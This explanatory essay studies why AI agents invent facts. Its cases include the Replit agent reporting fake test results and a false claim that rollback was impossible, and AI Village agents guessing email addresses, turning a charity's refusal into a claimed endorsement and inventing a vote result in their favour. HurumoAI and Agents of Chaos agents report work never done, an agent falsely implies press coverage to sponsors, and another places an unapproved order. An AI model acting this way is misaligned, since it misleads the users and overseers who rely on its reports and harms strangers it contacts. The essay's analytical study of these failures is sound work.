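A shared database explains the fake people better than it explains the agent's other inventions. Harmless test records could contaminate real data if both were in the same database. But that doesn't explain why the agent wrote in a performance report that broken systems worked, or why it gave the user test results that no test had produced. Those statements about the state of the app would have been false whichever database it used.

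### What the agent did not have

It is harder to identify what the agent lacked when it invented people than in the case of Claudius and the Venmo account. SaaStr had real contacts, and according to Gil's account the agent was writing fake entries over the company's actual data by day four, so at least some real rows were there. The agent may have lacked particular facts about the contacts, or people of the right type to show that a feature worked. The enrichment feature would have constantly needed facts about contacts, and neither of SaaStr's articles about the app names an outside source for them.

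The agent also lacked a working matching algorithm, and this time the user, Lemkin, didn't have one either. Lemkin wanted the app to match people well, but nobody had worked out how. The agent could have reported that it couldn't make the matching work. Instead, according to Gil, it built a fake algorithm.

Lemkin's next projects suggest that this gap mattered. For a calculator that estimates the value of start-ups, he first analysed more than 4,000 investment deals in Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, and tested the results on real data. He then gave the Replit agent three finished tables and asked it only to build the interface. *The brutal truth* says this approach produced a working calculator in a few days because the agent no longer had to devise a valuation method. The comparison is weak because the calculator was a much simpler app and Lemkin had more experience by then.

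The calculator still had a serious bug, a rounding error that put valuations of deals under $5 million out by 37 per cent and took three weeks to find. This happened with real data and a proven method, so supplying the missing input can remove a reason to make things up without making the result correct.

Masad also told TechTarget that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr's article on the release specifies that these were the documents on backup and rollback. This explains the agent's claim that no rollback was possible, which was also invented. The agent had never seen the recovery instructions, so it could not know that every version was gone. A truthful answer would have been that it didn't know whether Replit kept backups.

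The information was easy to find, though. The Stack quotes Replit's public quick-start guide, which describes how to return an app to an earlier checkpoint and says that this also reverses database changes. The Stack blames Lemkin for not reading it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim. Backup documentation is irrelevant to the fake people of 13 July, when there was nothing to recover.

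### Eleven warnings

Lemkin said in his video that he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do it, but it isn't clear what he meant by "it". In The Register's article, the remark comes directly after a mention of the 4,000 fictional people, so it reads as a ban on inventing them. Cybernews links it to the agent's changes to the code. SaaStr's article on the release supports the second reading, citing "eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS" against changes during the code freeze.

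If the warnings were about fake data, a lack of real contacts can't be the whole explanation, because the agent had been told that made-up ones were unacceptable and it could have left the page empty. If they were about the freeze, as SaaStr says, they are only indirect evidence about the invented people. They would show that repeated, emphatic instructions did not reliably stop this agent, which makes it less likely that one more instruction about fake data would have. In any case, Lemkin had been complaining to his followers about made-up data since 13 July, and it would be surprising if he had never raised it with the agent.

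Some instructions may have dropped out of the agent's context window during such long sessions. That is less plausible for the rule in replit.md, because the file stayed in the project and the agent could refer to it after the deletion. No published record shows whether the rule was in the context when the agent ran the command.

In SaaStr's *Why Vibe Coding Is on Fire But Also Can't Be Trusted*, Lemkin theorizes that when a request is repeated, Claude tries the first time, begins to cheat the second time and makes things up the third. He advises starting a new conversation after three attempts. He offers no counts to support this theory, and ten days with one product are a small sample. His timeline is at least consistent with it, as the first fake people appeared on the same day that he was repeatedly asking the agent to fix the same faults.

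## Why do agents write to email addresses and call on contacts that do not exist?

Nobody seems to have tried to contact the fictional people in Lemkin's app. In the autumn of 2025, another group of agents emailed real charities and journalists, but mostly at addresses that did not exist.

### The AI Village emails

The agents belonged to the AI Village, an experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, shares a group chat with the others and works towards goals that the organisers change from time to time. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, by Tekofsky, is the project's own account.

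One goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether someone is eligible for benefits, and then it and three other Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) promoted the tool to charities by email. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which the agents advertised to games journalists and podcast hosts. Over two weeks they attempted to send about 300 emails. They had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a human being. (Most of the emails also contained false statements.)

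"Attempted to send" is a later wording. When Willison (2025) quoted the passage in December, in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, it said that the agents "sent about 300 emails". Both versions are defensible, since an agent that presses "Send" has sent the message even if the mailbox doesn't exist, but someone who read the older version could easily think that 300 people received unwanted mail. Willison's quotation also gives no figure for the emails that arrived, so the "few dozen" may be a later addition too.

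If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 60, 80 to 90 per cent of the emails reached nobody. Tekofsky doesn't explain how the project counted them. A count based on bounce notices (automatic reports of failed delivery) would miss emails that arrived in a mailbox nobody reads.

Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. Two of its representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. So at least some of the emails got through, but it isn't clear whether the agents had looked up those addresses or guessed them correctly.

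The case doesn't show that Claude models invent addresses more readily than other models do. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails each, OpenAI's o3 sent none, and Tekofsky doesn't say whether those fourteen addresses were real.

It is also unclear which contact details the Claude agents were missing. They had web browsers, and most charities publish a general contact address, so they could usually have found a way to get in touch. They probably lacked the addresses of particular people, which organisations publish less often.

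### How an agent guesses an address

Suppose an agent wants to write to Maria Lopez, who runs programmes at a charity with a website at example.org. The most familiar format, first name and surname joined by a dot, would make her address maria.lopez@example.org. Other organisations use an initial and the surname (mlopez) or, if they are small, only the first name. Language models are trained on text that contains many such addresses, so an agent with her name and the domain can easily produce one in a common format.

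The guessed address will work only if Lopez still works there, the charity uses its website's domain for email, and its addresses follow the format the agent picked. If the chances of these were, say, 80, 90 and 50 per cent, and independent of each other, the address would be right about 36 per cent of the time. If the agent also had to guess who runs the programmes, its chances would be lower.

When the agent sends the email, its mail server gives the recipient's address to the charity's mail server. If that mailbox does not exist, the charity's server refuses the message and the agent receives a bounce notice. If the guess was right, Lopez gets the email and has no reason to suspect that the agent guessed her address. If the address belongs to a different M. Lopez, a stranger gets the email and the agent receives no notice. Some servers accept mail for any name at their domain, so a message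 to a nonexistent person produces no bounce notice.

A bounce notice helps only if the agent opens its inbox and connects the notice with the address it guessed. One of Tekofsky's captions describes Sonnet 3.7 trying to figure out why no one was answering its emails. It could probably have learned why from bounce notices in its inbox.

### Real addresses, unwanted mail

On 25 December 2025 the AI Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to send thank-you emails to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike received the email and posted a furious response on the social network Bluesky.

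This time the agent had looked the address up. Willison downloaded the data behind the Village's public replay page and reconstructed the sequence from the agent's status messages. Go's developers keep their code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where every recorded change (a "commit") carries its author's name and email address. The normal page for a commit hides the email address, but adding ".patch" to its URL brings up a plain-text version that shows it. Opus 4.5 reported finding Pike's address this way at 18:37 UTC. It then needed several sessions to type the subject and text into Gmail, and sent the email at 18:43.

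Before declaring success, the agent checked that it had clicked "Send", that the notice "Message sent" had appeared and that the number of emails in the "Sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59. An email to an invented address would have passed all these checks, because they only show that the message left the account. This address was reliable because the agent had looked it up earlier, which it also mentioned in its final report.

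Programmers who work on public code often leave their email addresses in it, whereas the head of programmes at a charity normally doesn't, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was more careful than the models that had written to the charities. The agent also thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other designers of programming languages, and Willison doesn't trace where it got their addresses.

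Pike received an unwanted email because the agents used his real address instead of inventing one. The older version of Tekofsky's page said that the agents' "fanciful nature" luckily protected people. Willison replied that this missed the point, because the problem was letting agents email strangers without human review. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

AI assistants can cause a similar nuisance when a person sends the email. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) summarises a report by the technology news site 404 Media, which received dozens of apparently AI-written messages over several months, many of them asking for help with technical problems. When staff asked senders how they had found the site, some shared conversations in which ChatGPT had suggested it and sometimes drafted the email. One of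 them, a man in Russia, had lost access to 13 years of photos and videos when Instagram suspended his account. The newsroom's address was real, and contacting journalists isn't absurd for someone who can't reach a company's support staff, but a newsroom can't restore an Instagram account.

### Hunter's test of invented addresses

The AI Village's figures come from a single episode with vague counts. Hunter, a company that sells email lookup and verification, published a larger test in 2026. It chose 125 real companies, including 25 famous ones, 50 mid-sized ones and 50 start-ups or small agencies. At each company it picked two or three roles that a salesperson might want to reach, such as head of marketing, which made 305 tasks. It gave every task in three wordings to nine models without lookup tools, or 915 prompts per model.

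Hunter contacted each recipient's mail server to check whether it would accept the address. Of 1,604 addresses with what the company calls a conclusive verdict, 76 per cent were invalid and 14 per cent valid. The other 10 per cent were at domains that accept any address, so the check could not show whether those addresses exist.

The overall figure hides large differences between models. Hunter reports the first two columns below for seven of the nine, and the third is calculated from them by division.

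| Model | Prompts answered with an address | Prompts answered with a valid address | Share of the model's addresses that were valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 19.5% | about 46% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29% | 13% | about 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 3% | about 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 1.4% | about 35% |
| Llama 3.2 | 33% | 1% | about 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15% | 1% | about 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 0.1% | about 5% |

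Nearly all the addresses given by Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which companies can run on their own computers, were wrong. These models lower the average, so "three in four" is too pessimistic for GPT-5.5 and too optimistic for Llama 3.2.

The models' responses depended heavily on how Hunter worded the request. When asked only for the address of, for example, a company's head of marketing, the models refused 27 per cent of the time and gave a concrete address on only 12 per cent of tasks. In the remaining cases they presumably explained where to look or hedged. When the prompt mentioned a cold outreach campaign (emails to people who have had no contact with the sender), refusals rose to 47 per cent. They fell to 1 per cent when the last prompt gave the model the role of a sales assistant and told it, "Don't leave the email blank", and to give its best guess if unsure.

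That last prompt asked for guesses, and a model that labels its answer as a guess hasn't presented an invented address as real. Hunter says it recorded every hedge but doesn't publish how many of the wrong addresses came with one. Some invalid addresses may also have been real ones that had gone out of use. The 76 per cent is therefore the share of emails that would bounce, and the share of addresses invented and presented as real must be lower. The test also counts a guess that reaches a stranger as valid, because the server accepts it.

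A company's fame made almost no difference to how often the addresses were invalid. Hunter gives invalid rates of 71 per cent for the famous companies, 74 per cent for the mid-sized ones and 71 per cent for the smallest. If the models had been recalling addresses from their training text, they should have done better on famous companies, because far more text exists about them. We'd expect similar rates if the models were applying a common rule to a name and a domain.

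Qwen refused the outreach wording 23 times out of 25 when Hunter asked about one company at a time, but filled in every row of every table when Hunter pasted ten companies into one message. An empty table cell looks like an omission, as does an empty recipient field to an agent trying to send an email.

Claude models refused more than any other family in Hunter's test, and the Claude app, which Hunter tried by hand with 60 companies, returned no addresses. But Claude agents in the AI Village invented dozens of addresses. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both the test and the Village, although Hunter doesn't list its results separately. The form of the request may help explain the difference. Hunter's prompts asked only for an address, so a model could consider whether to hand over someone's personal data. In the Village, agents had to fill in an address as one step towards a goal the organisers had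 set. The two settings differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

Hunter also gave GPT-5.5 access to its own search and verification tools and repeated the 915 prompts. The model ended with a valid address 78.1 per cent of the time, and 3 per cent of the addresses it gave were invalid, compared with 45 per cent before. It made nearly 5,000 tool calls and reported when it couldn't verify an address. The improvement is probably real, but the 3 per cent figure is partly circular, because the model checked addresses with the same verifier that Hunter used to mark the answers.

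The comparison also leaves out a free alternative, searching the web. Hunter did test ChatGPT's consumer app with web search on, but only for 60 companies. The app did not guess. It returned only ten addresses, all of which it had found published online, and eight were valid.

Hunter stands to benefit from these results, and its article ends by advising readers never to ask a language model for an email address unless the model can query Hunter. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. If the percentages refer to 915 prompts per model, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash alone produced about 297 valid addresses, but 14 per cent of 1,604 is only about 225. Hunter may have counted an address only once when a model repeated it, but it doesn't say so.

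There appears to be no independent measurement of how often models invent email addresses, and no first-hand report from 2026 of a sales campaign that failed because an agent made up its mailing list. Companies have little reason to publicise such a failure, and may blame a high bounce rate on an old list. Hunter's article opens with a recruitment consultant who had recently switched to ChatGPT to find prospects, but doesn't say what happened to her emails.

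### Wrong phone numbers

In most published cases of wrong phone numbers, an AI assistant gave the number and a person dialled it. A wrong number is more likely than a wrong email address to disturb a stranger, because a large share of a country's possible phone numbers are in use, while few of the possible combinations of names in email addresses belong to anyone.

The source of a wrong phone number is often unclear, so nobody can tell whether the assistant made it up or attached a real number to the wrong name. Radio New Zealand's *Timaru cafe inundated with calls after AI tool lists phone number* (2026) describes a café that received 15 to 20 calls a day for the local hospital. It took the staff a couple of weeks to work out why. The manager, Vanessa Keen, then asked a caller where she had found the number, and the caller said she had googled it. People who searched for "Timaru Hospital"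 apparently got the right number, while those who added "phone number" got the café's.

Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in AI at Victoria University, guessed that a Timaru website or community page had listed the two numbers near each other and that Google's model had mixed them up. That seems more likely than the model inventing the number, because Google's AI summaries draw on web pages and a mix-up explains why the café's number kept appearing. A made-up number with the right local prefix could also have reached a Timaru business, though. Google said it had fixed the problem.

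Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no deja de recomendar*, reports that a Spanish engineer called Fernando received at least eight messages or calls between August and October. An angry customer wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, a woman asked about laser treatment, and others wanted a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes or a car wash. Where he could find out how they got his number, most had got it from Google's Gemini Flash, but a Russian looking for work as a cook had got it from ChatGPT.

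Random invention can't explain this, because Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7. That leaves about 200 million possibilities, so the chance of random digits producing Fernando's number even twice is negligible. Perhaps his number appears on web pages next to the names of businesses, or perhaps something about its digits makes models likely to generate it. Only one of the eight contacts involved ChatGPT, but it slightly favours the web page explanation, since two companies' models could both have read the same pages.

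Less is public about the best-known case. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), Barry Smethurst in the UK asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private person's number. The word "leaks" in the title implies that the assistant had the number and disclosed it, but the summary, which a language model wrote, doesn't give the number's source. The source matters for prevention because keeping private numbers out of an assistant's data would stop a leak, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from making up a number that happens to be somebody's.

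Sometimes an assistant gives out a real number with a clear source. In a Gizmodo article that also mentions an Israeli software developer who got customer-service calls because of Gemini, the writer describes a test with his own number. ChatGPT gave one he had used for many years, apparently taken from a PDF of a records request he had once made, and warned that it might be out of date. The number in heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* was also real, but it belonged to someone posing as Facebook support, as the Canadian broadcaster CBC confirmed by calling it. That number did more harm than most invented ones. A Canadian man blamed Meta's assistant for misleading him, and PayPal refunded him $500.

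In other cases, the right number may not exist. Futurism reports that when users asked Meta AI for its phone number, it gave them the number of a reporter, Rob Price. It told at least one user to save the number in order to add the chatbot to group chats. Strangers from several South American countries then began contacting Price, believing he was Meta AI. A chatbot built into an app presumably has no phone number of its own, so it should probably have said that it had none.

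For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 prompts about brands to seven AI models. The models gave a phone number for 91 per cent of the prompts, and 64 per cent matched the brand's customer service page. The least accurate model, ChatGPT, scored 68 per cent, so the 64 per cent cannot be an average over the same answers. The figures make sense if the 64 per cent refers to all the prompts, including those that got no number. In that case, about 70 per cent of the numbers given were right and 30 per cent were wrong.

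Even 30 per cent would overstate how often the models invented numbers, because a model that copies an old number from a website hasn't invented it. Seer found that 59 per cent of the sources the models cited were third-party sites such as GetHuman, where numbers can be out of date.

### Made-up sign-up details and a renamed colleague

Online forms are likely to prompt many invented details, because a required field stops the agent until it enters something. Published cases are rare, though, and the closest one again comes from the AI Village. Tekofsky reports that o3 got stuck when the organisers gave it an empty set of memory notes and asked it to create a Twitter account. It proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. She doesn't say whether it opened an account with them.

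An agent can reasonably make up a password for a new account, and making up a name isn't much worse if the agent remembers that the name is fictional, but Tekofsky suspects that o3 forgot. When an agent condenses its notes to save space, it may keep the name but drop the remark that it is a placeholder, and then treat the name as a fact. She says that o3 turned placeholders into facts far more than the other agents did, but gives no counts. On another occasion, o3 insisted that it had a phone and that the team could rely on it to call venues for an event.

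An agent can also alter records to make a missing contact seem to be there. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated software company with 175 office tasks, in which agents could use a chat program to question colleagues played by another language model. In one task, the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave another user that person's name.

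Xu and colleagues describe this case in two sentences, without naming the model or the task, as an example of agents creating fake "shortcuts" that skip the hard part. Renaming the colleague wouldn't have helped the agent get an answer, because each simulated colleague had a profile with a particular role and responsibilities, and changing the display name in the chat program presumably didn't change that profile. Anyone who checked only the name at the top of the conversation would have concluded that the agent had asked the right person.

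## Why do agents report users, endorsements and results that never existed?

The Claude agents cited made-up endorsements and user numbers in their emails about the AI Village's benefits tool and puzzle game. The project records the agents' messages, memory notes and chains of thought, so Tekofsky could trace one of these claims back to the event that started it.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

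Heifer International sent one refusal to Opus 4.1, which understood it, and another to Sonnet 4.5. According to Tekofsky, the reply to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

Sonnet 4.5 read more into Heifer's reply than was there. It reasoned in its chain of thought that Heifer had declined politely but had still engaged with the email, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

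A charity can refuse a tool without opening it, and neither refusal was a review of the tool. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, calls Heifer's refusal "likely automated" in the essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. If so, perhaps nobody at Heifer even read the email. That is hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's statement that two different representatives replied, although an automatic reply can carry an employee's name.

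The claim grew as the agents put it into further emails.

| Agent | What it told other organisations | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" | Heifer's reply gave no opinion of it |
| Sonnet 4.5, to the charity GiveDirectly | Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded | The agent o3 had tested that |
| Sonnet 4.5 | A senior director had tested the tool | There is no sign that anyone at Heifer tried it |
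| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were joining | Heifer had refused, and no other charity had answered |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had highlighted the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes | The agent made this up |
| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally | Heifer had written to Opus 4.1 itself to decline |

Kozobarich quotes a version with numbers, in which Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90 per cent.

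Tekofsky describes the emails agent by agent and gives no dates, so it's unclear how much the agents copied from each other. She thinks Sonnet 3.7 arrived at roughly the same claims as Haiku 4.5 independently. If she is right, one message from Sonnet 4.5 was enough to prompt both agents' claims. A model that has read "Heifer validated our tool" and has to write a persuasive email can easily turn that into "Heifer uses our tool".

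Opus 4.1's case is the most puzzling of the four, because it had the correct information. Its memory notes, which the Village includes in every prompt, contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof and Opus 4.1's own record of the refusal. Tekofsky calls this "doublethink". She found no stated intention to mislead in any of the Claude models' chains of thought.

Kozobarich mentions that the agents had written the supposed validation into their notes as an essential element of all future outreach. A note like that works as an instruction for the next email, while a note about a refusal only records an event, and an agent writing a pitch has no obvious use for it. This is a guess, but it would explain how an agent could keep both notes without ever comparing them.

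The agents had no endorsement and could not have found one by looking harder or asking someone, so a truthful email could not have included one. There is no evidence that anyone believed the claims, since most of the emails went to addresses that did not exist and no other charity replied.

### Made-up players and testimonials

The puzzle game was a clone of Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort words into groups. The agents' first emails were mostly accurate, and this time no misread reply triggered the false claims. According to Tekofsky, the claims drifted away from reality over about five to ten emails. But Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, claiming to have followed the channel Wanderbots "for years" when the Village was only about half a year old.

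Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations nationwide had deployed the game. That claim fits the benefits tool better than a word puzzle, so the agent may have mixed up the two campaigns. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a daily warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and player numbers.

The only chain of thought that Tekofsky found behind these inventions was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which reads like an item on a list of what to put in a pitch. Start-ups often include such figures in emails to journalists, so a model that has seen many of these emails has learned that a pitch has a place for a number. The line explains the number's purpose but not its source, and Tekofsky reports no step in which the agent looked for the real figure or noticed that it had none. The agent could have sent the pitch without player numbers,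 though not without a recipient.

One line is weak evidence, and a chain of thought may not include everything that influenced the text that follows. But the gpt-oss-20b agent at Andon Labs noted in its reasoning that it had no real names, and Sonnet 3.7 doesn't seem to have made a similar observation.

### Did some models invent less?

All seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful, and Tekofsky calls it the most honest agent so far. GPT-5's seven emails repeated the Heifer claim and contained other made-up endorsements. She suspects GPT-5 would have made more outrageous claims if it had sent dozens.

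Seven emails are too few to show much about Gemini. If it invented something in one email in five, it would still send seven truthful ones in a row about 21 per cent of the time. The Claude agents' first emails about the game were also mostly accurate, and seven is within the range where they started to become less accurate. But GPT-5 invented things within seven emails, so the difference between it and Gemini may be real.

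An agent's truthfulness in one kind of task also doesn't reliably predict its truthfulness in another. Sonnet 3.7 had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until Tekofsky read its emails. In a goal where the agents tested their own abilities, it reported that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. Opus 4 worked through the same goal very quickly by describing documents instead of writing them. It also reported success on a program with no working functions and claimed some features that didn't exist. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it hadn't matched any pieces.

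Gemini's false statements were more often claims of failure than of success. It blamed software bugs when it had pressed the wrong button, and then gave up. A model that does this will do well in any count of false successes, even if its reports are wrong in other ways.

The o3 agent invented the result of a vote on its own leadership. It had taken the lead while the agents were organising an event for humans, and people in the chat urged the agents to hold an election. One agent voted for o3, one voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained by accident because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. Users then encouraged a public vote and asked for the result, and o3 made one up in its own favour without checking. It could have looked up the real count, as Sonnet 3.7 did, and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against it.

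### How a placeholder turns into a fact

Tekofsky's suspicion that o3 forgets which of its details are placeholders depends on how the Village's agents keep their notes.

According to Kozobarich, an agent starts each session with a prompt containing its identity, goal, tools, recent chat messages and memory notes. It then takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions it has to decide what to add to the notes, and when they get too long, it summarises them and continues with the summary. Within a session, she says, the agents often catch their own mistakes by checking the log of their actions. But after several summaries, the notes contain only the conclusion, without the original doubts about it.

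Suppose an agent needs a contact name for a form and can't find one. It enters "Sam Reed" and writes in its notes that this is a stand-in until somebody supplies the real name. The first summary of the notes shortens this to "Contact: Sam Reed (stand-in)", and the second to "Contact: Sam Reed". Each cut looks reasonable, because a later session will need the name and the remark only takes up space. An agent that reads the last version has no reason to doubt the name. If it passes the name to a second agent, that agent won't have the old notes.

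The name and password that o3 made up for a Twitter account could have come about through these steps. Tekofsky gives two more examples of o3 inventing what it lacked. When it couldn't find some data, it created "synthetic" data and recorded that in its notes. When the organisers gave the agents empty notes and asked them to create a personal website, o3 made up a person called Alex Doe as the subject of the website.

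Both examples show the start of the process more clearly than the end. The word "synthetic" was still in the notes when Tekofsky saw them. "Doe" is a traditional English surname for an unnamed person, so a human reader would probably have guessed that Alex wasn't real. The claim that o3 later loses such labels rests on Tekofsky's overall judgement.

She also notes that o3's placeholders are often unusually plausible. A plausible placeholder can be mistaken for real data once the notes are summarized. If the agent in the example had entered "NAME MISSING" instead of "Sam Reed", the entry would have been recognizable as a placeholder however many times the notes were shortened.

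However, losing the label can't explain the Heifer claim, because Sonnet 4.5 never labelled its conclusion as doubtful and Opus 4.1 still had the refusal in its notes. Shorter summaries may have made things worse, but longer notes would not have fixed either problem.

### A company staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff gave his agents much longer notes, but they still treated things they had invented as facts. In the summer of 2025, for his podcast *Shell Game*, he began building HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and employees were all AI agents. Maty Bohacek, a student and AI researcher at Stanford University, helped him connect several services so that the agents could use email, telephone and Slack.

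In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff explains how the agent Kyle Law, the chief executive, came to have an invented past. Kyle's original prompt gave it little more than the role of a start-up person thinking of co-founding a company. When Ratliff phoned it and asked it to say more about itself, it said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in the prompt. The system saved the conversation in a Google document called "Kyle's memory", which the agent consults in every conversation, and from then on Kyle repeated the story whenever someone asked. Each repetition went into the document too, which Ratliff thinks has grown to about 300 pages.

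In this case, nobody had labeled Kyle's past as invented. It went into the document as if it had happened, like the invented security meeting in Claudius's notes.

The first invention was fairly harmless, since Ratliff had cast the agent as a founder and asked for a biography, and an improvising actor would also have made one up. But Kyle also wrote to investors, who were not taking part in a scene. Its pitch described the company as the first that an AI had co-founded and led. Ratliff doesn't say whether the pitch mentioned the Stanford degree. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Kyle also claimed the company had raised a seven-figure investment, but Ratliff says in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that it had raised nothing.

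People outside the company could plant false memories too. Ratliff found that if a stranger mentions a trip with Kyle that never happened, the agent will agree that it did, claim to remember where they ate and save the relationship in its memory.

The agents' false reports of work are harder to excuse than the biography. Ratliff told Scientific American that agents would phone him unexpectedly to describe things they claimed to have done that day but had not. One told him that the company had done user testing and had 200 users. Rock-Torcivia writes that Ash, the chief technology officer, gave a detailed report on a 40 per cent improvement in the app's mobile performance when no development work had been done.

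Ratliff's explanation is that the agents tend to make things up when they don't know what is going on. His description of the system suggests a more specific one. The agents did nothing until something triggered them, such as an email, a Slack message or a calendar alert. If an alert prompted an agent for an update, but nothing had prompted it to do the work, it had to give one with no work to report. Ratliff doesn't draw this connection himself, and he may have seen false reports that it doesn't fit.

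He is a first-hand witness, but he was making an entertaining programme about what agents get wrong, and the interviews concentrate on the best stories. He estimated that about 10 per cent of what the agents told him was made up, but he said this during a joke about employing liars, so it shouldn't count as a measurement. He also warns Clearer Thinking's listeners that nobody can interpret an experiment like Anthropic's shop without the full prompt. This also applies to his own agents, whose full prompts he doesn't quote in the interview.

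The agents did build a working app, and Ratliff says thousands of people have used it. Because the agents reported true and invented things in the same confident tone, he had to check the reports himself, which Rock-Torcivia says created more work for him.

### The Manchester meetup

Another group of agents organised a technology meetup in Manchester on 1 April 2026. Three humans oversaw the seven agents, according to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*. Gaskell, the agent that dealt with the outside world, ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and tools.

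The Guardian reported that Gaskell contacted about two dozen potential sponsors and falsely implied that the newspaper was covering the event. Press coverage would suggest to a sponsor, as Heifer's approval would have to a charity, that somebody else already took the project seriously. Gaskell was also emailing reporters at the time, so it may have turned an invitation to a journalist into a promise of an article, much as Sonnet 4.5 turned a refusal into a review. Without the text of a sponsor email, it's hard to tell whether Gaskell invented a specific commitment or only sounded too hopeful.

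The agent Gaskell offered Semafor's reporter an "exclusive". When the reporter asked, it turned out that Gaskell had offered the same exclusive to others.

The event did find real sponsors. The website OpenClaw Manchester (2026) lists the hotel chain Motel One, the data company Upstash and the consultancy Equal Experts. Motel One hosted the meetup, which about 50 people attended, and Equal Experts' head of AI gave a talk. It isn't public whether any of the sponsors had received the false claim about The Guardian, or whether it affected their decision to sponsor.

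The website also states that Gaskell organised the event "entirely", which doesn't fit with its having three human overseers. Semafor reports that one of the agents lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval, so at least one person intervened. At least one retelling of The Guardian's article says Gaskell arranged the catering, while Semafor says another agent did. Semafor's information came from Gaskell, which provided details when the reporter asked for its raw logs, so the account is only reliable if Gaskell relayed those details accurately.

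### Do other agents correct the error?

In the Heifer case, the other agents did not catch one member's mistake. The four Claude agents and GPT-5 all repeated the claim, including the one that had received a refusal of its own.

Kozobarich describes other Village episodes in which a group made an error harder to correct. In one, the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting. They took the logs of their search as evidence that the document had existed. In a history of the Village, Opus 4.5 later called the incident a formative moment in which the agents chose to trust their shared experience over the authorities. Kozobarich adds that the agents usually accept human corrections readily.

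In another episode, agents were building a game together, and each day those who rolled a one on a virtual die had to sabotage it by secretly adding a reference to an egg. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, and Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet 4.5 denied it, even after Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped message log. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information, although its report was true.

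In the same game, DeepSeek invented a clue. It interpreted the uneven indentation in GPT-5's code as a hidden message, converted the spaces into a string of Es and Gs, and treated the result as a possible secret reference to an egg. The agents voted GPT-5 out. The agents knew from the rules that some players were deceiving them, so these episodes probably overstate how suspicious and confused agents would be in ordinary work.

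Kozobarich also summarises an experiment on the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. Researchers put AI agents in group discussions where other agents offered persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. Afterwards the agents had adopted the false claims as memories. The researchers planted these falsehoods deliberately, whereas Sonnet 4.5 came up with its claim on its own, but in both cases agents trusted another agent's confident claim over information they already had.

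In a larger study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents with email accounts, persistent notes and a shared chat server. Twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them for two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and in several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed it was not.

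For example, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email program instead and announced that the reset was complete. The agent had lost access to its own mail and had not properly verified that the secret was gone. Unlike in Ratliff's phone calls, the agent had taken a real action, but it reported it as if the job was done.

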